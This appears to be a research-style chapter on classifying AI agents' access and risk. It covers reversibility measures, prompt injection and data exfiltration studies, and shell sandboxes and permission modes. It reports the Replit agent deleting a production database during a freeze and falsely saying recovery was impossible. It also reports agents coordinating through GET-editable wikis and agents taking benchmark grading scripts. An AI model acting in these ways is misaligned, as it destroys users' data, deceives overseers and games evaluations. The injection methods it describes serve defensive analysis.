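Krakovna and colleagues chose relative reachability over a simpler measure, 1 − R(s; s′), which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The simpler measure gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability distinguishes these cases, although its penalty levels off quickly. With ten databases and a delete button for each, the penalty is 0.5 for deleting one, 0.75 for deleting two and 0.999 for deleting all ten.

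The penalty does not distinguish serious losses from trivial ones, because it weights all states equally. If one of the three lights burns out permanently, half of the eight arrangements become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5, the same as for the database. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula allows different weights, but someone has to set them by deciding what is valuable.

The result also depends on the baseline, the state with which the present is compared. If the baseline is the starting state, the measure includes changes the agent did not cause. For example, new mail arrives in the mailbox while the agent works, and an agent penalized for that change would have a reason to block the mail. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may have a reason to undo its own useful work. In one test environment, a vase is moving along a conveyor belt towards a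 fall, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, the penalty gives the agent a reason to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Their solution compares each action with doing nothing at that step, then projects both outcomes forward to catch delayed effects. If D scheduled a program to wipe a folder at midnight, the folder would look intact at first, and only the projection would reveal the loss. In small grid worlds, relative reachability with this baseline avoided the bad incentives they had identified, while the simpler measure failed to distinguish small from large damage under every baseline. They do not claim to have solved the side-effects problem.

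The penalty applies to a single change, so an access rating needs to summarise all the changes an agent could make. Taking the worst of them, with γ = 1, gives the following.

| What the agent can do | Size (bits) | Worst penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flip three light switches | 3 | 0 |
| Overwrite a 1,000-byte scratch file | 8,000 | 0 |
| Delete one database | 1 | 0.5 |
| Delete any of ten databases | 10 | 0.999 |

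Size and reversibility need separate axes, and the importance of what the agent can affect should be judged separately from both. The largest action space in the table is harmless, while the smallest can destroy a company's records. A combined score would also hide what the operator should do. Narrowing the scratch-file tool would shrink the action space by thousands of bits without making anyone safer. The delete button needs a confirmation step or a backup, whatever other tools the agent has.

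### Backups, undo and compensating transactions

Outside toy examples, reversibility depends mostly on recovery methods set up beforehand. An *undo* function records recent changes in a program and reverses them. A *backup* is a copy of data from an earlier moment, and restoring it loses everything added since. *Point-in-time restore* adds a log of later changes to the copy, so an administrator can replay them up to just before a mistake.

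When nobody can erase an action, a *compensating transaction* offsets it with a new one, such as a refund or a cancellation. The result may differ from the original state. For example, a hotel can keep a cancellation fee, and a bank statement will list both the payment and the refund. A second email from C to the conference organisers would also be a compensating transaction.

A backup changes the reachability calculation by adding a path from "database gone" back to "database exists". The path counts in the formula only if the agent can take it or the model of the environment includes an administrator who restores data. But an agent that can reach the backup may also be able to delete it. Suppose it can delete either copy and recreate one from the other. Losing one copy then carries no penalty, but losing both leaves only one of the four possible states reachable, for a penalty of 0.75.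 A backup folder on the same laptop does little to protect D's owner, because the shell can delete it along with the original.

A well-known case from July 2025 shows how hard it can be to judge reversibility during an incident. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

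The rollback did work. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the agent had wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". The accounts differ on the method but agree that Lemkin got the data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation had already described a rollback that covered database changes.

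The deletion was reversible, but the agent's account of it was false. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin recovered the data because he ignored the agent's advice. The freeze had failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion "should never be possible" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases reduces what the agent can reach, and better rollback makes its mistakes easier to repair.

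Recovery is also limited in time and in what it covers. According to Replit's *Data recovery* page, customers can now restore a production database to any moment in the past 7 days on the Core plan, or 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. Restoring the database does not restore the application's code, so a customer who needs both has to restore each separately to the same point in time. A Core customer can therefore reverse the same deletion on day 6 but not on day 8, although the agent's tools and permissions have not changed.

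### Measuring the tools agents have

No survey has computed empowerment or relative reachability for agents in use. The available measurements are cruder, but they cover far more agents. Stein collected 177,436 public Model Context Protocol tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them by NIST's categories of perception, reasoning and action. Stein estimated use from monthly downloads from two software registries.

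Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools published by registered companies. Totals for the whole period show a different pattern when action tools are measured as a share of published tools.

| Category | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |
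| General-purpose environment | 14.3% | 45.4% |
| Narrow environment | 85.7% | 54.6% |

Developers have published many narrow tools for reading data, but tools for acting, often in wide environments, make up a much larger share of downloads than of published tools. The shifts toward action and toward wide environments are connected, since 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers (servers are the packages in which developers publish tools) involved the ability to act, for example by controlling a browser.

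To check the classifier, Stein asked people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning to label samples of 100 items each. On perception, reasoning and action, they agreed with the classifier 81% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.7. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. On whether an environment was general or narrow, they agreed 72% of the time, but kappa was only 0.3. Most environments are narrow, so raters who called nearly everything narrow would often agree by chance. The labels used to measure the rise in action tools are therefore fairly reliable, but the 45.4% figure for general-purpose environments could change noticeably with different raters.

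Downloads are also only a proxy for use, since they count installations rather than calls and miss tools that run on a remote server or come from a private copy. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 servers to download data. The method treats each installation as one use of every tool in the package, so installing a server with 20 tools counts 20 times as much as installing a server with one, even if the agent never calls most of the 20. Download data over-represents developers. IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, a registry that also hosts tools remotely.

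The categories do not capture reversibility, because editing a file and sending cryptocurrency both count as action. Stein estimated stakes separately by matching tools to occupations in O*NET, a US government database that includes a survey asking workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools matched occupations with mid-range ratings, such as systems administration, though payment tools were a fast-growing exception. But the ratings describe whole occupations, and tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the safer tasks. For example, a medical tool might process images without being able to authorise a prescription. Stein suggests that future surveys separate actions by duration, reversibility and consequence.

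### Measuring what agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines tool calls instead of installations, using a sample of 998,481 calls from the company's public API. Claude classified each call based on the accompanying system prompt and conversation, and judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its human involvement figures as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

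Claude also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and riskier actions did not always score higher on autonomy. Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks that a system was running averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic considers these scores more useful for comparing actions than as absolute values.

The 0.8% is compatible with Stein's 65% because the sample counts calls rather than agents or tasks. Nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit files hundreds of times and a developer can usually reverse those edits. A coding agent that makes 200 edits and sends one email adds 200 reversible calls and one irreversible call. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a request that set off 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). But irreversible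 calls are almost certainly concentrated in certain kinds of agent, and every email C sends would count as one.

The estimate covers only Anthropic's customers from late 2025 to early 2026, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They could not always tell real actions from tests, and believe that many apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations. Claude also had to judge reversibility from the text around a call, which may contain nothing about backups or who controls them. For example, a command that deletes a database looks the same whether or not the company can restore the data.

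## Is an agent that can only read low-risk?

Configuration A of the mailbox agent cannot delete a message, pay a bill or write to anyone. If it misreads the invitation to Lisbon, the owner gets a bad summary, but the invitation is still in the mailbox and a second attempt takes little effort. Relative reachability would give A no penalty for anything it does, because every state of the mailbox stays as reachable as before. A's answer also can't affect anyone else until the owner acts on it.

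Several classification schemes therefore rank read-only agents lowest. The efficacy matrix scores them E.0 in every environment, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat its scores as a guide to both risk and impact. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also hold that a system unable to influence its environment is not an agent, so E.0 is an odd score for an agent.

### Amazon's scopes

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a scheme with four levels. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* illustrates each with an agent that arranges meetings:

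- **Scope 1, No Agency:** a person starts the agent, which follows a predefined path and only reads. It searches calendars and suggests free times.
- **Scope 2, Prescribed Agency:** the agent can prepare changes, but a person must approve each one. It sends invitations only after approval.
- **Scope 3, Supervised Agency:** a person starts the agent, which then books meetings without further approval.
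- **Scope 4, Full Agency:** the agent starts itself. It notices in some meeting notes that people agreed to meet again, checks their calendars and sends the invitation.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Cloud Security Alliance), Huang (2025) objects to the name "No Agency" because a read-only agent still words its own queries, chooses which sources to consult and decides what is relevant. It can also collect scattered personal records in one place or reveal something confidential by inference, and an organisation needs access logs and query limits to prevent this.

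Huang's second objection is that the scale merges two dimensions, the data operations an agent can perform and its autonomy. The step from Scope 1 to Scope 2 adds the ability to change things, while the later steps only remove human oversight. The scale therefore has no proper place for an agent that only reads but runs by itself around the clock. Huang's example is a fraud detection agent that analyses millions of payments a day and flags suspicious ones, but cannot block them. It has the access of a Scope 1 agent but the autonomy of a Scope 4 agent.

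Huang instead proposes a grid with three kinds of data operation (read-only, write-only, and both) and three levels of autonomy. Huang multiplies the two ranks, each from 1 to 3, to get a risk score. The fraud agent scores 1 × 3 = 3, while an agent that writes but needs approval for almost every decision scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang also calls the fraud agent inherently less risky than the writing agent because it only reads, which contradicts the scores.

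The score also omits how much the agent reads and how sensitive the material is. Huang deals with these separately, by capping the fraud agent at 100,000 queries an hour and raising an alert when one session accesses more than 50,000 customer records.

### Web requests carry information out

An agent opens a web page by sending a request to a server. The request contains the page's address, which often includes search terms, and whoever runs the server can record it. Configuration B sends such requests whenever it searches the web. If it reads about a trip in a private email and then looks up flights to Lisbon for those dates, the search company learns where the owner may be travelling and when.

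*MosaicLeaks* (2026) introduces a test for this kind of leak, using research agents that combine a company's internal documents with web searches. An adversary who sees only the accumulated web queries tries to work out what the agent was researching, answer questions about the internal documents, and state true facts about the company without being given any questions. Each query may be harmless by itself, but a series of them can reveal a project even if nobody attacks the agent.

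A web request meant only to read data can also change the server. *HTTP Semantics* (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force's specification for web requests, defines a method as "safe" if the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET, the method browsers use to load pages, is safe in this sense. The definition covers only the client's intention, so a server may still respond to a GET request by writing to a log, charging an advertiser or altering its data.

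Restricting an agent to GET requests makes it read-only on the web only if websites don't let those requests change anything. Some old public wikis accept edits through GET. *LLM WikiLeaks* (2026) reports that agents used these wikis to exchange information and coordinate with one another while doing timed web-retrieval tasks between May and July 2026. The agents' posts identified them as OpenAI's, and their operators had restricted them to GET requests to make them read-only. The surviving record contains 14,591 revisions across 4,579 pages, including a moderator's deletions.

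### What an agent reads can redirect it

Prompt injection reaches an agent through what it reads. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares runs in which the agent read planted instructions with runs in which the instructions were present but the agent never read them. The behaviour the instructions were meant to cause occurred in 20.4% of the first group and 0.2% of the second. These agents had tools for acting as well as reading, but the comparison suggests that nearly all the effect depended on reading the instructions.

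An injection can change which messages a read-only agent opens, what it searches for and what it tells its owner, even though it cannot give the agent new tools. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted marketing message gets the assistant to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Configuration A may be unable to mark the email as read, but it can leave it out of the summary, so the owner may still miss the deadline.

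### Opening a file can have effects

Reading a file sometimes requires a program to unpack or convert it first, and that step can affect the computer before the model sees the contents. Even opening an email may mark it as read, so an owner who relies on the unread marker could miss the message.

Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Step-Zero Attack*. They combined seven harnesses with six models and gave each of the 42 agents only the location of a compressed archive, which would expand to far more data than its listing showed. In 32 cases, the extracted files exceeded a 4 MiB disk limit, and in 26 of those this happened before the model had seen any file from the archive. Every agent stayed within the limit when given a harmless archive with the same visible listing.

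The agents didn't know about the limit, and 4 MiB is small for a modern computer, so the experiment measured their default caution more than any serious damage. Archives that truthfully declared their large size caused overruns just as often. The agents also had tools for running commands, so they weren't strictly read-only. But a developer could easily give a read-only agent a tool that unpacks attachments, which would have the same problem. Qin and colleagues addressed this with an extraction tool that counts bytes as it unpacks and stops at the limit. None of the 28 extractions that went through this tool exceeded the limit, and the agents still completed 25 of 28 extraction tasks.

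### People act on an agent's answers

An agent that only answers questions can still cause harm if someone relies on a wrong answer. Configuration A might report that the conference fee is due in June when it is due in May, or repeat a stranger's claim that the organisers have changed their bank account. The owner would then miss the deadline or pay into the wrong account. The agent doesn't need the kind of persuasion tested in debate experiments, because an owner who asked for a summary already expects to rely on it.

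Research on *oracle AI* addressed this problem before modern language models existed. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They considered systems much more intelligent than people, whose goals might be flawed. Such a system could choose answers for their effects on the listener, or persuade its keepers to release it. They examined physical isolation, resetting the system between questions and shaping its goals, and criticised each. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

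Also in 2012, Karnofsky proposed a related idea, *tool AI*, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. A tool AI would work like a map program, which calculates and displays routes but leaves the driving to a person. If the system has no goals of its own, it has no reason to manipulate its user. Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such systems would lose out to agents. Tools are slower because they wait for a person, and agents can also become more intelligent by choosing their own actions, including which data to gather and which calculations to run. Branwen accepts that tools may be safer but doubts that people will keep using them.

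In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke tried to remove the incentive to manipulate. They proposed two designs:

- A *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only on occasions when a random process hides its answer from everyone and an automatic check later scores it. For example, it might predict tomorrow's temperature, and the next day's measurement would determine the score. Influencing readers cannot increase its reward, because nobody reads the answers that count.
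- A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose from a short list of answers, which leaves little room for a manipulative message.

The first design works only for questions that an automatic process can score without anyone acting on the answer. The second makes an oracle much less useful.

Configuration A resembles an oracle because it acts only through its answers. Oracle theorists worried mainly about an AI's own goals, but the main danger with A is that its answer could serve the goals of anyone who knows the owner's email address. Limiting A to "yes" or "no" would make manipulation harder, but the owner could still get the wrong answer. Configuration B isn't an oracle, because its searches reach outside servers without passing through its owner.

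### The lethal trifecta

Software developer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has a simple test for agents that could leak data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

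An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, look up private information and send it to the attacker. A mailbox provides the first two by itself, because it holds private messages and anyone can send mail to it. The third, a way to send data out, is hard to rule out because Willison counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link for the user to click. Configuration A could therefore have all three if the program displaying its answers loaded images from addresses the model had written. Displaying the answers as plain text without active links would close that route.

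Willison lists products in which researchers found this problem, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. Users who combine tools from different sources have no vendor to do this for them. One set of tools for GitHub, a site where developers store code, had the whole trifecta because it let the agent read public comments from anyone, open private projects and publish changes.

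### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injected instruction could also make an agent delete files or post messages, so Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the third property to include changing state. In Meta's version, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
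- it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should operate only with supervision, such as a person's approval, or another reliable check. The rule is a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. The name comes from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline that browser code should combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

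Meta describes three ways an email assistant could follow the rule. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or send mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Meta also treats web requests as external communication. In its travel assistant example, the agent may open only URLs from trusted sources, because a URL the agent composes could contain private data.

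In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule but objected to its diagram, which labelled the overlap of untrusted inputs and state change "safe". Willison pointed out that an agent with both can do harm even without private data, and that making an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, private or not. An agent without that property could write only to systems that don't matter for its user's security, such as a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

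Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the operator now has to decide which systems count as sensitive. The definition is also centred on the user. Meta's example of an agent without private data is a research assistant that fills out forms on arbitrary websites. It could spam strangers without exposing its user's data, and Meta says the rule doesn't address spam. The wiki incident was a similar problem because the agents' edits affected wikis run by other people.

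The rule also treats misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome. That may be reasonable for an agent that can also move money, but an agent in configuration A can do harm mainly through misleading answers.

### Measured leak rates

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could search a company's knowledge base and open web pages. Ordinary research assistants have these tools, none of which is meant to send messages. A user asked for a summary of a web page that contained planted instructions, and the researchers checked whether a confidential item from the knowledge base reached a server they controlled. They ran 1,068 variants of the attack on each model.

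| Model | Runs that leaked the item |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |

Model size, roughly measured by the number of parameters, did not predict the leak rate. Rall and colleagues attribute much of the variation to how developers trained their models to handle conflicting instructions. All the agents had the same access, so the difference between frequent leaks and none came from their propensities. The researchers tried each variant only once per model and used no safeguards outside the model. They also directed every agent to the malicious page, so the results don't show how often an agent would come across one.

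*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, that could make web requests. Private data leaked in 423 of 480 attack runs (88.1%) and in none of 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer shown to the user gave no sign of the leak. The rate was high because the private data was already in the prompt and the agent had only minimal instructions, which favoured the attacker.

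Lan and colleagues also compared defences, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model to ignore instructions in web content reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%. Marking the web text as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved domains reduced leaks to zero by restricting the agent's access, but it did not change the agent's propensity to leak, and the model still tried to leak data in all 30 runs. The list could still fail if an attacker compromised an approved site.

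Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition with Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, in which 464 participants attacked 13 of the most advanced models of the time. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also highly capable. Across the models, capability correlated only weakly with resistance to attack. The agents could use tools, edit code or operate a computer, so these aren't rates for read-only agents. Most scenarios also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack. Dziemian and colleagues consider the results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for.

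A low attack success rate offers limited protection to a mailbox that anyone can write to repeatedly. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 0.5%, an attacker who sent 200 messages would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one message will probably resist similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from failures.

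The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Gray Swan reran the competition several times, most recently in August 2026. It lists theft of private data among the irreversible harms that the scenarios test. A leak is irreversible in Waghmare and Sufi's sense because an outsider has seen the information. Relative reachability would not count the leak if the list of states covered only the owner's files, since a leak leaves them intact.

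### Classifying configuration B

Configuration B reads the mailbox and searches the web. The schemes classify it differently, from the bottom of the scale to a combination that requires supervision.

| Scheme | Where B belongs | What determines this |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's grid | Read only, untrusted environment | Tool permissions and who controls the inputs |
| Efficacy matrix | E.0, or E.2 if influence through answers counts | How much the agent changes, and where |
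| AWS's scopes | Closest to Scope 1, No Agency | Whether it can make changes, and who starts or approves its work |
| Rule of Two | All three properties, so it needs supervision | Whether an attacker could complete a harmful chain |

NIST doesn't rank the cells of its grid by risk, so placing B in the read-only column doesn't contradict a warning from Meta. The E.2 score comes from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's treatment of ChatGPT-3.5, which, like B, only answers people. AWS's Scope 1 fits B imperfectly because B chooses its own searches, while Scope 1 agents follow a predefined path.

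The main disagreement is whether a search query counts as an action. The efficacy matrix and AWS's scopes don't count it because B does not use it to change anything. Meta and Willison do, because an outsider can receive the query, and B's mailbox supplies the private data and the untrusted text needed to misuse it. If B's search tool could contact only one search company and never opened the pages it found, an attacker would have more trouble collecting the data, although the company would still receive the queries.

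The owner could also split B's work into two sessions. One would read the invitation without internet access and report the city and dates. The other would search for flights and hotels without mailbox access, using only those details. Neither session would have all three properties, and a malicious travel site could obtain at most the city and dates. The owner would have to copy the details between sessions, and a misleading email could still put the wrong dates into the first session's report.

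## What changes when an agent gets a shell instead of a fixed list of tools?

Configurations A, B and C of the mailbox agent use a few tools, each of which does one thing its developer chose. Configuration D adds a *shell*, a program such as Bash that runs typed commands by starting other programs. A command might list a folder or copy a file. A user can also feed one command's output into the next, repeat a command for every file in a folder, or save a series of commands as a new program. A *code interpreter* runs programs written in a language such as Python. An unrestricted interpreter can start shell commands, and a shell can start an interpreter, so an agent with one often has both.

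The developer of a fixed list of tools can describe the effects of every call before the agent starts work. The agent can still make calls in any order and put any text in a file, so there may be infinitely many possible outcomes, but they all consist of the same few kinds of change. With a shell, the agent writes the action itself, and nobody can list everything its commands might do. The limits come from outside the tool and depend on which files the shell's user account can open, which network addresses it can contact and which programs the machine has.

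*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) grades agents' tools in three levels: none, known tools and arbitrary tools. A shell fits the top level, because an agent with a shell can write a tool it lacks.

### One folder, five tools or a shell

Suppose a developer builds an assistant for a folder of travel documents and gives it five tools: list, read, search, create and rename. The last two refuse any name that another file already has. A second developer gives the same model a shell that can read and write in that folder. (The shell also needs to read the system's own programs, or it could not run anything.)

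| Question | Five tools | Shell with the same file rights |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read every file in the folder? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it add and rename files? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it change the text of an existing file? | No | Yes |
| Can it delete a file? | No | Yes |
| How does it rename 500 files? | 500 calls | One command |
| Can it run other programs? | No | Yes, any that its account may start |
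| Can it contact the internet? | No | Only if the system allows it |
| Can it leave a program running afterwards? | No | Yes, unless the system stops it |

The two agents differ on deletion because file permissions are coarser than tools. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, which documents Codex's access settings, "write" access covers modifying, creating, renaming and deleting files. A developer using these settings cannot let a shell create files without also letting it delete them.

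The five-tool assistant can read everything in the folder, add files and rename them, but it cannot alter or destroy existing contents. This classification holds for any model, even one taken over by a prompt injection, as long as the five functions work as described. It would be wrong if the rename tool silently replaced an existing file, but a reviewer could find that mistake by reading a short piece of code.

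An agent with a shell might do anything to the folder that the machine's programs can do, and the classifier can't be more specific than that. The network settings determine whether the documents could leave the laptop, and the classifier can't infer those settings from the name "shell." Even so, the shell agent and the fixed-tool agent both fit the "constrained write" column of NIST's grid.

Relative reachability ranks the two agents in the wrong order. It penalises the five-tool assistant for each file it creates, because the assistant cannot delete files and so cannot reverse the change. The agent with a shell can write any contents, so it can get from any state of the folder to any other. With γ = 1, its penalty is therefore 0 even if it deletes the only copy of the budget. The formula assumes the best possible policy, which includes retyping the lost file exactly, even if no one remembers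 its contents.

### Why developers choose shells

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, which predates today's coding agents, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeAct, in which each action is a piece of Python. They argued that one program can loop over many items, store intermediate results and pass one tool's output to another, while an agent with ordinary tool calls needs a separate action for each item. The agent can also use existing software packages and learn from error messages, and models have already seen a lot of code in training.

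Cost is another reason to let an agent write code. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* explains that with ordinary tool calls, tool descriptions and results pile up in the prompt, which makes agents with hundreds or thousands of tools slower and more expensive. If the agent writes a program instead, the program can process the results and return only the answer.

A shell also spares the developer from writing a tool for each task. The harness in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes fifteen tools, but a model typically uses two, one for Bash and one for editing files.

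### Success rates and costs

Wang and colleagues compared code with JSON and plain-text tool calls on 82 tasks that needed several tools. Code had or tied for the highest success rate in 12 of 17 models. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. Most of the open models solved almost none of the tasks in any format.

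Newer models benefit more consistently from writing tool calls as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 309 tool-calling questions, and 11 did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini did about 20 to 27 percentage points worse with code, largely because incorrectly written line breaks crashed their programs. The tools only recorded the calls, so the test measured whether models could write the right calls, not whether they could finish a job.

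*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) tests models on 119 tasks in a simulated workplace with 42 tools and checks the results in the simulated systems.

| Model | Success with JSON calls | Success with code | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 84% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 70% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 36.1% | 55.5% | 90% |

Gemma's gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. The code versions also depended on handwritten notes describing what each tool returns. Without the notes, Gemma's success rate fell to 66.4% and Nemotron's to 16.0%, both well below their results with JSON. Qwen's success rate barely changed.

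In these three studies, the programs mostly called tools from a list. *Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) examines what a shell adds by comparing interfaces on two sets of office tasks. One has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and the other has 480 in banking, consulting and law. "Typed tools" are fixed functions with specified inputs. Each cell gives the average score, which includes partial credit, and the estimated cost per task.

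| Interface | Company, Claude Opus 4.8 | Company, GPT-5.5 | Professional, Claude Opus 4.8 | Professional, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9%, $1.20 | 45.3%, $0.66 | 41.1%, $0.73 | 39.8%, $0.52 |
| Programs that call typed tools | 52.9%, $0.64 | 45.1%, $0.54 | 40.1%, $0.61 | 37.8%, $0.48 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2%, $0.55 | 66.3%, $0.60 | 47.2%, $0.60 | 45.5%, $0.42 |
| Shell only | 69.4%, $0.37 | 67.1%, $0.56 | 48.5%, $0.48 | 44.6%, $0.40 |

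The shell raised the score in all four cases, while letting the model write programs that call the typed tools saved money but raised the score in only one. Adding typed tools to the shell made no detectable difference. Opus fully completed 24.1% of the company tasks with typed tools and 50.6% with the shell. The choice of interface made the least difference in corporate law.

Some of the shell's advantage probably came from wider access. Mak and colleagues wrote the company's 60 typed tools themselves, and these covered the services the tasks needed but not everything a shell could reach. During development, some agents with a shell used this wider access to take answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, and others read the files behind the simulated co-workers instead of messaging them. Before the reported runs, the researchers blocked the site with the scripts and encrypted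 the co-workers' files, which limited what the shell could reach without changing the shell itself.

Shells are less useful for some coding tasks. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) reports that preventing Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from running code while it repaired programs lowered its success rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points and cut its token use by 56–62%. Codex's token use fell by at most 13%. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang (2026) limited both agents to a single code execution tool. Their success rates did not differ significantly from those with more tools, and in three of four settings the single tool cost about the same as the cheapest alternative or less.

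### How coding products grade shell access

Codex has three sandbox modes, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes as follows:

- **Read-only:** Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands.
- **Workspace-write:** Codex can also edit files and run routine commands within the workspace, which is normally the project's folder.
- **Danger-full-access:** Codex runs without file or network restrictions.

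These modes classify access, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex has to ask the user. Under "untrusted" it asks before running any command outside a trusted set, under "on-request" it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under "never" it does not ask. OpenAI uses the term "full access" only for danger-full-access combined with "never".

The operating system enforces the sandbox. In workspace-write mode, commands have no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Some folders inside the workspace also stay read-only, including those that hold Codex's settings and the project's version history. Web searches normally use an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, which reduces the risk of prompt injection but does not remove it. *Running Codex safely* describes the configuration OpenAI uses internally, which permits only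 the first two modes and no open-ended network access.

Claude Code has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each lets the agent do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, file edits and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second model approves |
| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks |
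| Don't ask | Only tools the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Everything |

Most of these modes vary only the agent's autonomy, because even in Manual mode it can run any command its user approves. "Don't ask" also restricts access, since it refuses any action not approved in advance. Interactive sessions now start in Auto mode, in which a separate model reviews actions and blocks those that exceed the request or seem to follow hostile text, though Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that this mode does not guarantee safety.

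Claude Code's sandbox limits what a shell command can reach, but it is off by default. When it is on, the operating system enforces it, and the default settings let commands read almost the whole computer but write only in the working folder and a temporary one. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out private keys, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access.

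An agent labeled "sandboxed" can still act outside its sandbox. According to Anthropic, the sandbox covers shell commands, but file tools and local MCP servers run outside it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. In Manual mode the user decides, in Auto mode the second model decides, and in Bypass mode the command runs without a prompt. By default, commands run without the sandbox if it cannot start.

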